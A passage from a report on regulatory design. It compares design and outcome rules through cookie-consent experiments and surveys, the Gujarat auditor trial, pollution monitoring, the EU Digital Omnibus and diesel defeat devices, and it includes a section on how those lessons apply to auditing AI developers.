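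Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran the largest field experiment, reported in *(Un)informed Consent*. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different consent notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. 37% of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner, but only 3% with a bar across the top. Ticking the boxes in advance had a larger effect than position, which Nouwens and colleagues summarise as a rise in acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. A link to the privacy policy did not make visitors more likely to interact with the notice. Such a link is easy to require and easy for an inspector to find, but this experiment gives little evidence that it helps people choose.

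### Why acceptance rates differ

These results are hard to turn into a legal threshold because acceptance rates for neutral banners vary widely between studies. *A survey of user studies as evidence for dark patterns* (Bielova, 2023) reports two studies in which 72% of participants accepted and three in which 53% to 60% did. In the later French experiment, 83% accepted.

The longer version of that review, Bielova's *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns* (2022), compares ten studies and attributes their differing results to sample size, location, audience and context. Some studies tested a banner on a few dozen students or acquaintances, and others on thousands of strangers. Europeans had been clicking on cookie notices for years, while most Americans had not. The two studies that found 72% acceptance used real websites in Germany and Denmark, while two that found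 lower rates were a Spanish laboratory experiment and the American browser study.

Bielova suggests that people accept more readily on real sites because those sites have trained them to. The French result supports the idea that people accept out of habit, but participants accepted even more often on invented sites than on real ones. They were also paid to finish a task, which may have made them hurry.

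The rates also depend on whom the researchers count. Visitors to the German site could ignore the notice and carry on reading, and about half did. The 72% figure covers only those who clicked, so it corresponds to roughly 36% of all visitors. The French participants had to choose before they could continue. A firm could report the same behaviour to a regulator as a 72% or a 36% acceptance rate, whichever looked better.

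The studies agree more closely on the effect of hiding the refusal button. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points in the first American study, by about 30 in another, and by 13 in France, where few people refused in the first place. A British experiment with 228 people found no clear effect, but about 94% of participants accepted across all the banners, which left little room for an increase.

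This difference matters for the choice between rules. To write a design rule, a regulator mainly needs to know that a feature has a harmful effect, and the evidence on hidden refusal buttons is good enough for that. To write an outcome rule that caps acceptance at, say, 70%, the regulator needs the correct number. The same honest banner might pass in one country or year and fail in another.

### Experiments as the outcome test

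A regulator could judge each site by an experiment instead of a fixed number. The site would show a neutral banner to a random share of its visitors and its own banner to the rest, and it would fail if its own banner produced noticeably more consent. Location, audience and context would then be the same for both banners.

Suppose the law allowed a difference of three percentage points. If about 72% of people accept the neutral banner, a test that usually detects a difference that size needs roughly 3,500 responses to each version. The German shopping site had 15,000 to 20,000 visitors a month, about half of whom would respond, so it would need about a month. A large platform could finish in minutes. For a small site, a design rule takes much less work to follow, because the owner can copy a banner that the regulator has approved.

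The airline dialog shows why such a test might be worth running. When Machuletz and Böhme returned to the site in mid-2019, the airline had changed the yellow button so that it no longer selected everything once a user had ticked a box. By the autumn it had changed the ticking logic again. A design rule written for the original button would already have been out of date, while a comparison with a neutral banner would apply to each new version. But the firm would have to repeat the test after each big enough change, and somebody would have to decide which changes those are.

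Habits that people formed with earlier banners also affect the comparison. In the French survey, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data online in any way, but only 17% refused or customised on the neutral banner. A site could match the neutral banner exactly and still record consent from many people who did not want to give it. Bielova and colleagues therefore recommend judging banners against people's stated preferences as well. They estimate that between 31% and 48% of people would refuse or customise on a banner that let them follow their preferences.

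All three banners that pushed towards refusal produced rates within that range. But a matching total does not prove that the people who refused were the ones who wanted to. Suppose 31 of 100 visitors want to refuse, and a confusing banner makes everyone click more or less at random, so that 31 refuse. The totals would match, but only about ten of those 31 would have wanted to refuse. A sound test would compare each person's choice with their preference, which means asking people what they prefer as well as counting clicks.

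Regulators have begun to use this kind of evidence. CNIL cited a user study in its 2021 decision on Facebook's consent banner. Bielova notes that wider use is difficult because a study should ideally test the exact banner in dispute. Running a new study for each case would be slow, so she suggests that researchers test the most common designs in advance. This would help regulators write better design rules, but it would be less useful against a firm that invents a new design.

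Machuletz and Böhme were reluctant to call for more specific rules. The law already requires free and informed consent, and they thought a court could find the dialogs they studied unlawful on that basis. They also doubted that better dialogs would justify the time millions of people spend on them, and preferred a standard that lets browsers send people's preferences automatically.

### Making firms prove that customers understood

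In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the legal scholar Lauren Willis proposes a more general outcome rule. Regulators would stop prescribing the form of disclosures and require firms to show, by testing, that enough of their customers understand the important costs and risks of what they bought. For some products, the firm would instead have to show that customers use the product in ways that suit their circumstances. The firm could choose its own means, such as a clearer form or a short video. If no explanation worked, it would have to simplify the product.

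One argument for this approach is that firms easily defeat design rules. Willis's earlier article *When Nudges Fail* (2013) discusses a 2010 American rule that barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments unless the customer had opted in. Banks adopted the required default but marketed the opt-in heavily, and the customers who overdrew most often were especially likely to sign up. The rule set the default but left banks in control of nearly everything customers saw afterwards. Under a comprehension test, banks would have to use the same marketing skill to make customers understand the fees.

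It is harder to decide what score is enough. In the experiment with the airline dialog, researchers ran a small comprehension test by asking participants which purposes they had agreed to. In the group without the yellow button, 90% answered correctly, compared with 73.5% in the group that saw the airline's version. A pass mark of 80% would fail the airline's version, while a mark of 70% would pass both. The right mark depends on how much harm a misunderstanding does, so it cannot be determined from these data. With only about 50 people in each group, the lower score also has a margin of error of plus or minus about 12 points, so a firm near the pass mark could pass or fail by chance.

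The choice of sample can matter as much as the pass mark. These participants were computer science students, and 68% of them could explain what a cookie is. A firm that chose its own sample would have a strong incentive to choose people like them. The regulator or an independent tester could instead draw names at random from the customer list, but many of those people would not reply. Utz and colleagues received 110 survey responses from 29,712 visitors who had interacted with the notice or stayed on the site for more than 30 seconds. People who answer such surveys are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't.

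The firm could also tailor its disclosures to the test. If it knew the tester would ask about the monthly fee, it could print the fee in large type and leave the cancellation charge in the small print, so the tester would need to vary the questions and keep them secret until the test. A firm might also raise its score by turning away customers who are likely to misunderstand, such as people who read the language poorly. This could protect some of them from a bad product, but it could also deny them a useful one.

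Despite these problems, Willis's proposal gives regulators a better target than a banner's acceptance rate. A banner can have a high acceptance rate without manipulating anyone, but a customer who cannot say what they agreed to has not given informed consent. The approach is most practical where a firm has many customers and the regulator can cover the important facts in a few questions.

### Changing who pays the auditor

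Both design and outcome rules need someone to check compliance, and the inspected firm often hires the checker. The Indian state of Gujarat has used such a system since 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

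The plants nevertheless chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system for two years. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

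The researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without using them to reward or punish anyone, to compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range.

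Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot fully explain the improvement.

The plants' average emissions also fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once. More honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

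The main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody checks the readings. Higher pay without checking may also achieve little, because auditors can take both the higher pay and a bribe. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

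### When and by whom pollution is measured

Plants in both halves of the Gujarat trial knew in advance when the auditor would visit, so an owner could switch on a filter for the day. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) examined this problem in the United States, where many air-quality monitors under the Clean Air Act take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the federal government publishes in advance. Zou used satellite data to estimate particle pollution around these monitors on days with and without readings.

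This is a natural experiment. The researcher did not arrange the comparison but could treat it almost as if somebody had. Because a week has seven days and the monitoring cycle has six, monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week. Weather has no six-day cycle. If nobody responded to the schedule, pollution should therefore have been about the same on monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found it was about 1.6% worse when the monitors were off. The average gap is small, but it was larger when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of breaching the standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped make the air cleaner on those days.

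The monitors worked correctly, and nobody had to falsify a reading. The false impression came from using readings taken every sixth day to represent all six days. Measuring daily or on unpredictable days would prevent this but cost more.

In China, local officials had an interest in good air-quality figures and could influence the data before it reached the central government. From 2012 the government introduced automatic stations that sent readings directly to the centre, with different cities switching on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone and colleagues made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of fine airborne particles, typically rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

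Satellite measurements showed no matching jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after automation, which suggests that the earlier figures had left people less protected than they wanted to be. The legal limit and the pollutant stayed the same. Automation mainly changed whether people with an interest in the result could alter the data.

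### What carries over to AI developers

Consent experiments are easiest to apply to AI products with many ordinary users. A chatbot company can show two versions of a privacy setting to random groups and ask what people understood. The duties on frontier AI developers mostly concern rarer and more technical matters, but a regulator could still use a comprehension test to apply the outcome rule for transparency mentioned earlier. It might give a developer's risk report to twenty independent specialists and fail the developer if most of them could not say what the developer had tested, what it had found and what would have stopped the release.

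Twenty specialists are a very small sample, and the choice of a few of them could decide the result, so the developer should not choose the panel. The test would also show only whether the report was clear, not whether it was true.

The Gujarat trial bears more directly on audits. Auditors of AI developers, like auditors of textile makers, have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Illinois's ban on payment that depends on the findings does not remove this reason, because developers will still choose their auditors. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would address the problem, and some proposals for auditing AI developers include similar safeguards.

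Such a scheme would be harder to run with few firms. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an honest auditor could lose one client and find others. If only five developers needed an audit each year, losing one client would mean losing a fifth of the market. Back-checking one audit in five would mean checking one developer a year, so a regulator would do better to repeat part of every audit. Researchers also couldn't learn much from a randomised trial with five firms, so evidence on AI audits will probably have to come from case studies and repeat checks.

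AI products also change quickly. In Gujarat, the typical back-check took place ten days after the audit, when the plant still had much the same boilers and drains. An AI developer might change its model or filters in that time, so an auditor and a back-checker could report different results and both be correct. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and filters that the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it, which isn't possible with a plant's smoke. The law would have to require the developer to keep the copy and give the second team access.

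The Chinese evidence suggests looking at who handles the data before a regulator sees it. A developer that decides which events count as incidents and writes the summary itself has the same opportunity to manipulate the data as a local official who handles pollution readings. Sending some safety logs directly to a regulator would reduce that opportunity, but unlike pollution readings, the logs could contain users' private conversations and trade secrets.

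The lack of an agreed measure is a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and back-checkers used the same procedures, so a false pass could be identified by comparing two numbers. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer took "appropriate" steps under the developer's own framework. If a second auditor disagrees, that does not show that the first was biased, since both may be giving honest opinions. Until regulators and developers agree on at least some tests that different teams can repeat with similar results, nobody will be able to calculate the error in much of auditors' work, so auditors cannot be paid for accuracy on that work.

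## Surveys of consent banners in use

A consent banner is much easier to audit than an AI developer's safety work, because a program can visit thousands of sites and record what each one shows. Researchers have run such surveys since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, over a period when regulators gradually turned a broad principle into a design rule. A few surveys also test whether clicking "refuse" had any effect.

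### What the consent rule leaves open

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly need. The GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the visitor must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Scrolling down the page is therefore not consent, and under the GDPR's preamble, neither is a box the site ticked in advance. Visitors must be able to agree to one purpose without agreeing to another, find out which companies will get their data, and withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

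The text doesn't mention a "refuse" button. It compares giving consent with withdrawing it later, but it sets no rules on how many clicks a first refusal may take, the colour and position of buttons, or how often a site may ask again. Many sites get their banners from specialist suppliers, known as consent management platforms, which compete for customers who want visitors to agree. In 2019 OneTrust, one of the largest, advertised that its banners could "maximize user opt-in".

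Nouwens and colleagues, whose browser experiment measured the effect of hiding the refusal button, also surveyed how sites designed their banners. In September 2019 they ran a program over the 10,000 most visited sites in the United Kingdom and collected 680 banners made by the five biggest suppliers. They set three minimal requirements that a program could check. Consent had to involve a clear action such as clicking a button, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional purpose or company could be switched on in advance.

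Of the 680 sites surveyed, 80 (11.8%) made refusing as easy as accepting, had no pre-ticked options, and counted only a clear choice as consent. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 12.6% let visitors refuse in as few clicks as it took to accept. About 56% had pre-ticked options. About a third treated something other than a clear choice as consent, most often a visit to the page.

Not all of this was letter-only compliance. Pre-ticked boxes contradict the GDPR's preamble, and counting a visit as consent ignores the regulation's definition of consent. The missing refusal button is a better example, because a firm could argue that no article required one. Firms also had a weak defence for pre-ticked boxes, since the preamble guides interpretation but is not binding. The EU's Court of Justice removed that defence in its *Planet49* judgment of October 2019.

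Whether a site passed seems to have depended heavily on who supplied its banner. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used a banner from Quantcast. None of the Quantcast banners in the sample relied on implied consent. Only seven of the 401 sites that used the other four suppliers passed. Nouwens and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators concentrate on the suppliers, since changing a few products could correct thousands of banners.

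The 11.8% figure is an upper limit for the sites examined, because the program ignored the size and colour of buttons and did not judge whether the information was useful. Where a banner listed the companies that would receive data, the median list had 315 names, and the descriptions would have taken about half an hour to read. Such a list arguably satisfies the duty to name recipients but informs almost nobody.

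The sample covered only sites with banners from one of five suppliers, but researchers who examined other sites by hand found much the same. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined 300 consent notices on news sites and described designs that "circumvent the intent of GDPR". A later review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), reports that 297 of the sites used such designs.

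### The symmetry rule

Regulators responded by becoming more specific. In 2020 France's CNIL recommended that sites let people refuse cookies with the "same degree of simplicity" as they accept them, according to JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022). On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Facebook users had to click a button labelled "accept cookies" to begin refusing them, Computer Weekly reported. CNIL had warned Google about its banner in February 2021.

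CNIL still had to connect the extra clicks to the words of the law. According to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook*, it reasoned that people expect to consult a website quickly, so a slower way to refuse pushes them towards agreeing, and their consent is then not free. CNIL was reading the law by its purpose, and the owner of the two-screen banner would find that reading hard to answer. It ordered both companies to make refusing as simple as accepting within three months, or pay €100,000 for each further day, which would have added €36.5 million to the fine over a year.

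The resulting design rule is cleverer than most because it sets no fixed number of clicks and instead compares the refusal button with the firm's own "accept" button. Firms want accepting to be effortless, and whenever they make it easier, they must make refusing easier too. A list of forbidden layouts would have needed constant updating, as the case of the airline with the yellow button showed.

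Private enforcement helped. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, wrote to the owners of 500 sites that used OneTrust's banners before filing formal complaints, and by August 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. The European authorities then set up a joint taskforce to deal with such complaints. Its January 2023 report broadly supported CNIL's position, although a few authorities disagreed because the ePrivacy Directive does not expressly mention a refusal option. The Italian authority even advised in its guidance that a visitor's first action on a site should serve to give consent and never to refuse it. A firm operating in several countries could therefore still find a regulator whose guidance supported the narrow reading.

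### What changed on the page

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of visible banners. The researchers replayed archived versions of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. Most of the growth came in two bursts, in 2022 and 2024.

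France gives the best clue to the cause. Dimova and colleagues saw no comparable rise there after CNIL published its recommendation, or in March 2021 when the grace period for following it ended. After the fines, 16% more French sites had a refusal option by March 2022. Another 22% added one by September, after Google had announced a new banner for its own sites. The design rule apparently had little effect until CNIL showed that it would punish a famous company for ignoring it. The evidence is thin, though, since only 81 French sites had a banner for the whole period, and noyb was pursuing its complaints at about the same time. One member of the research team also works for CNIL.

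Between countries, however, the presence of refusal options correlated more strongly with published guidance from the authority (0.62) than with the number of cases it had brought (0.42). The calculation covers only 23 countries, and authorities that publish guidance probably differ from the rest in other ways too. In Slovakia, which had neither guidance nor recorded cases, 43% of sites offered refusal in 2024, slightly more than in France. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere in Europe influenced sites there too.

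No major supplier of consent banners moved all its customers to a design with a refusal option, though any of them could have done so by withdrawing its other designs. In 2024, 55% of sites with a Cookiebot banner offered refusal, compared with 13% of those using a free product called Cookies Consent and 27% of those that had built their own. Regulators had mostly pursued site owners, so suppliers risked little by continuing to sell what their customers wanted.

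These percentages are not directly comparable with the 11.8% from 2019, because the earlier survey applied three requirements to British sites, while the historical one mainly looked for a refusal option. When comparing countries and suppliers, Dimova and colleagues counted an option on any screen of the banner, so a two-screen banner could pass. The archives also did not reproduce many banners, and the program found only 53% of those that people found by hand. The upward trend is probably real, but the exact level is uncertain.

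A regulator can get faster results by checking the biggest sites one by one. In January 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office announced a review of the country's 1,000 most visited sites, having already raised concerns with 134 of the first 200. By that December it reported that more than 95% of the 1,000 met its expectations. The office was reporting on its own campaign, and owners knew their sites were being checked. Still, the change was far faster than any in the archive data, which suggests that many owners had been waiting to see whether anyone would check.

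### What happens after the click

In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) tested whether the buttons on consent banners work, which cannot be determined by counting them on the visible page. Many banners follow an industry standard, the Transparency and Consent Framework, which has them store the visitor's answer as a short code. Advertising companies on the page can request the code to learn what the visitor has agreed to. The researchers wrote a program that posed as an advertiser and requested it.

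The researchers first visited 1,426 European sites without interacting with the banners. On 141 of them, about one in ten, the banner had already registered consent to at least one use of the visitor's data. They then manually refused everything they could on 560 sites in languages they could read. Refusal was possible on 508 sites, but 27 of those still stored consent to all five of the framework's purposes. To be cautious, the researchers counted only sites where the code showed consent to all five, and where two testers disagreed, they kept the result with fewer violations. Counting pre-ticked boxes and banners with no way to refuse as well, they suspected at least one violation on 304 of the 560 sites.

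This is an outcome check on a small scale. The tester makes a choice and sees whether the system records it, regardless of the banner's design. A site with two identical buttons, approved wording and the regulator's preferred layout still fails if it records consent after the tester has clicked "no". The check needs no evidence of motive, so it catches a programmer's mistake as readily as a deliberate deception. An inspector of AI safeguards can similarly either confirm that a misuse filter exists or send it dangerous requests to see what gets through.

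But the check can also miss problems with a banner's design. On a two-screen banner, most visitors click "accept", the code correctly records "yes", and the site passes.

| Site | Inspection of the page | Check of the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal hidden on a second screen, answers stored correctly | Fails under the symmetry rule | Passes |
| Equal buttons, refusals stored as consent | Passes | Fails |
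| Equal buttons, answers stored correctly, advertisers ignore them | Passes | Passes |

The last row is included because the stored answer is itself only a proxy for tracking. Matte and colleagues counted the requests that each page sent to known tracking companies. The average was 22.5 before any choice, 28.8 after a refusal and 39.6 after acceptance. Refusing led to 27% fewer requests than accepting, but more than doing nothing. Matte and colleagues suspect that some advertising scripts wait until the visitor has answered, whatever the answer. A request to a tracking company does not prove that the company built a profile, and much of the trade in data happens between companies' servers, where researchers cannot observe it from a browser.

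*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) summarises European studies, which found that 40% to 92% of sites, depending on the sample, set tracking cookies before visitors had agreed.

CNIL has since used this kind of evidence in its own cases. The clothing retailer Shein's site had a "Refuse all" button, but EDPB's *French SA* reports that the site still placed new cookies and read old ones after visitors clicked it. CNIL also objected to the information in Shein's banners, but an inspector who checked only for a refusal button would have found no problem. CNIL fined Shein €150 million, the same amount as Google. In October 2026, according to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, it fined two companies of the French retail group Fnac Darty €7 million after inspectors examined the data leaving the Fnac app. The app had been sending a third party a user identifier and the products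 each person viewed, without the users' consent.

The Fnac order goes further than a fine by giving the companies one month to demonstrate that their new tool obtains consent where the law requires it, after which they must pay €10,000 a day if they haven't. This moves the burden of proof to the firm, much as an effectiveness duty does. But CNIL decided the case 31 months after inspecting the app in March 2024, and the Shein case took about two years. A crawler can test a thousand sites in a day, but a regulator then has to establish what happened, hear the company's defence and write a decision that will survive an appeal.

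### Substitutes for the refusal button

A firm that loses one way of collecting consent can look for another legal ground. The GDPR also lets companies process some personal data without consent for their "legitimate interest". Two studies that Aziz and Wilson cite found advertisers abusing this ground to disregard refusals on more than 70% of the sites sampled. Even if a visitor clicked "reject all" and the banner stored the refusal correctly, the advertiser would claim that it had never needed permission. European regulators had already said that legitimate interest was not an appropriate basis for tracking people for advertising. After they put pressure on the industry over its consent framework, a new version closed the gap.

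Many publishers have chosen a more open substitute, the *pay-or-consent wall*, which lets a visitor accept tracking or buy a subscription without it. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard began offering this choice in 2018, and news sites in Germany, France, Italy and Britain followed. Some had previously offered a refusal button. Meta adopted a similar model for Facebook and Instagram, with consequences under the Digital Markets Act. The two buttons can be the same size and equally easy to click, but the one for avoiding tracking leads to a payment form.

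It is harder to judge whether a consent-or-pay wall is letter-only compliance than it was for the two-screen banner. *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (2020) argues that consent is not free if refusing it brings a detriment, and counts being shut out of a site as one. Publishers reply that journalism costs money and nobody has a right to read it free. They can also appeal to the law's purpose, which the owner of the two-screen banner could not do, because readers who pay do get the privacy the law is meant to protect. French and British regulators accept such walls in principle if, among other things, the price is reasonable.

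A fee for refusing tracking may be reasonable on one site but unreasonable when many sites charge it. If a reader uses fifteen news sites and each charges €4 a month for access without tracking, refusing tracking on all of them would cost €720 a year, so nearly everyone will accept it on most of them. A regulator who examines one publisher at a time would miss this combined cost.

The surveys provide little evidence of how many publishers now make visitors pay to refuse. Dimova and colleagues deliberately excluded these payment walls from their measure because national authorities judge them differently. A site with such a wall would normally pass a check of stored answers, since a stored "accept" matches what the visitor clicked. Results on both measures could therefore keep improving while visitors gain no privacy.

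### Did people get the privacy they wanted?

The researcher programs a crawler to refuse consent or to do nothing, then checks whether the site complied. The result shows what would happen to a person who made that choice, but not how many people wanted to make it or how many clicked "accept" because they were in a hurry.

The French banner experiment suggests that this gap is large, since even with two equal buttons, far fewer people refused than said they were uncomfortable sharing their data. Even if every site in Europe passed both the page inspection and the stored-answer check, many people would probably still agree to tracking they dislike. To measure this, a survey would have to ask real visitors what they want, record what they click, and trace what happens to their data. None of the surveys does all three, and tracing the data would require access to advertisers' systems.

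The surveys also cannot measure how banners affected everyone else. A site that refuses to track loses advertising income, and each additional banner, lawful or not, takes up visitors' time. Someone who thinks cookie tracking does little harm could accept all these measurements and conclude that the consent rule itself needs changing.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission reached a partly similar conclusion in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025. The package would require sites to offer a one-click refusal and limit how soon they may ask again. It would also require them to respect a signal sent by the browser (Article 88b), so that people could state their preference once and see fewer banners.

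The Council, which represents the member states, removed the browser signal from its draft on 18 June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that intensive lobbying preceded the removal. In September, nineteen digital rights groups asked for the article to be restored and for the signal to be binding for each company and each purpose, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). The position the Council agreed on 21 October still puts no duty on browsers, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026).

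The EU Council's position for the Digital Omnibus talks would make a site wait four months after a refusal before asking for consent again. It would also exempt some cookies from consent, including those that measure ads matched to a page's content and those that limit how often a person sees an ad (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

The waiting period limits how soon a site can ask again after a refusal, which the symmetry rule does not. Suppose a visitor refuses 80% of the time, and the site remembers an acceptance but asks again on the next visit after each refusal. Even if the buttons are equal, the chance that the visitor has refused every time after ten visits is only 11%. With a four-month wait, the site can ask about three times a year, and the chance of a full year of refusals rises to 51%. The true effect is likely smaller, because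 people who refuse once tend to refuse again. But a small number in a statute is easy to check, and a site would struggle to reinterpret it.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, but in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described its political groups as still far from agreement. Negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a position, and either side could bring back the browser signal.

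California requires companies covered by its privacy law to treat a browser setting called Global Privacy Control as an instruction not to sell or share a person's data. Aziz and Wilson tested this and other ways of opting out on 7,896 popular sites in late 2025. In their data, 83% of the advertising companies never received either of the industry's standard codes for passing on such choices. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced the advertising material that pages loaded, including tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit.

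Some of that material may be lawful, since the Californian rule restricts selling and sharing data but does not ban advertisements. Still, the result suggests that a browser signal would fix the problem with banners more reliably than it would stop tracking. Sites could no longer hide the refusal option, because the browser would send the refusal for the user, but a regulator would still have to check what advertisers did after receiving it.

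## Emissions measured in the laboratory and on the road

A regulator can't tell whether a consent banner works without finding out what visitors wanted. Car exhaust is easier to judge because engineers can weigh the pollutants in it. The EU has limited nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health and help form smog, since the late 1970s. For years, many diesel cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted several times as much on the road.

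### How the laboratory test worked

A manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU only after a national authority has approved its type. Until 2017, approval of a car's exhaust emissions relied on a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), an English High Court judgment on diesel cars, describes the procedure.

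The manufacturer supplied a car to represent the type, and a driver took it through a set preparatory drive. The car then stood for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30°C, until its oil and coolant were within two degrees of the room's temperature. Technicians placed its wheels on rollers that imitated the resistance of a road. During the test, the driver followed a line on a monitor that showed the required speed at each second. The car completed an urban pattern that never exceeded 50 km/h four times, then a faster pattern that briefly reached 120 km/h once. The rules also fixed the gear changes for manual gearboxes.

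The test drive covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes. The laboratory collected the exhaust in a bag, measured each pollutant and divided the amount by the distance. It then adjusted the result for wear and for the periodic cleaning of the soot filter. For a Euro 5 diesel car, the final NOx figure could not exceed 180 milligrams per kilometre. The next standard, Euro 6, lowered the limit to 80, or about 0.9 grams over the whole test.

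Regulators had good reason to fix so many conditions, because two laboratories that test the same car should get the same result and rival manufacturers should face the same test. But each fixed condition also helped software recognise the test or helped engineers prepare for it.

| Fixed element | How software or engineers can use it |
|---|---|
| Known speed for every second | Software compares the car's speed with the pattern and changes mode when they diverge |
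| Rollers | Software notices that the wheels are turning but the steering wheel is not |
| Known duration | A timer relaxes the emission controls when the test should be over |
| Room at 20 to 30°C | The controls weaken in colder or hotter air |
| Cold engine at the start | The controls weaken after a restart with a warm engine |
| Car supplied by the manufacturer | The manufacturer picks the version likely to score best |

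Manufacturers gained from weaker controls because every method of reducing NOx has drawbacks. Exhaust gas recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces NOx but generally increases soot and fuel consumption. A NOx trap stores the gases and typically needs a burst of extra fuel several times an hour to clear it. Selective catalytic reduction converts NOx with a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, that needs topping up. A manufacturer that relaxed these controls outside the test could save its customers fuel, AdBlue or repairs without changing the official result.

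### Two American cases

In October 1998, seven manufacturers that held 95% of the American market for heavy-duty diesel engines settled charges that they had installed defeat devices. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx) in a 20-minute laboratory test, but their software changed the engine controls during highway driving, and NOx emissions rose to as much as three times the limit. The companies had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, which in 1998 alone emitted 1.3 million tons of excess NOx, or 6% of all NOx from American cars, trucks and industry. Coglianese and Nash report that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

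The companies paid a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then a record for an environmental case. This was only about $64 per engine, though the whole settlement, including cleaner engines and repairs, cost them more than $1 billion.

The engine makers denied polluting illegally and said that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known about the test, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. An article from the Independent Institute also argues in their defense that the agency had approved the electronic controls and that the engines met its standards precisely on its own tests. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the engine makers had broken the rule or had only exploited a poor test.

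The settlement required the companies to pass supplementary tests. The EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) went further, requiring makers of heavy-duty diesel engines to measure emissions in use with portable equipment, starting with 2007 models. The EPA did not take the same approach to passenger cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* reports that the agency tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory and otherwise relied largely on the manufacturers' tests.

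Volkswagen sold about 499,000 diesel cars with two-litre engines in the United States between the 2009 and 2015 model years. Their software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Outside the test, the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit. Another 85,000 cars with three-litre engines had a timer set to the length of the test, and emitted up to nine times the limit once it ran out. Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

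In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion for the two-litre cars, including $10 billion to buy them back. The settlement came to roughly $29,000 per car. A manufacturer that knew it would pay that much would be very unlikely to cheat, so Volkswagen's managers either misjudged the penalty or thought detection very unlikely.

### The road measurements

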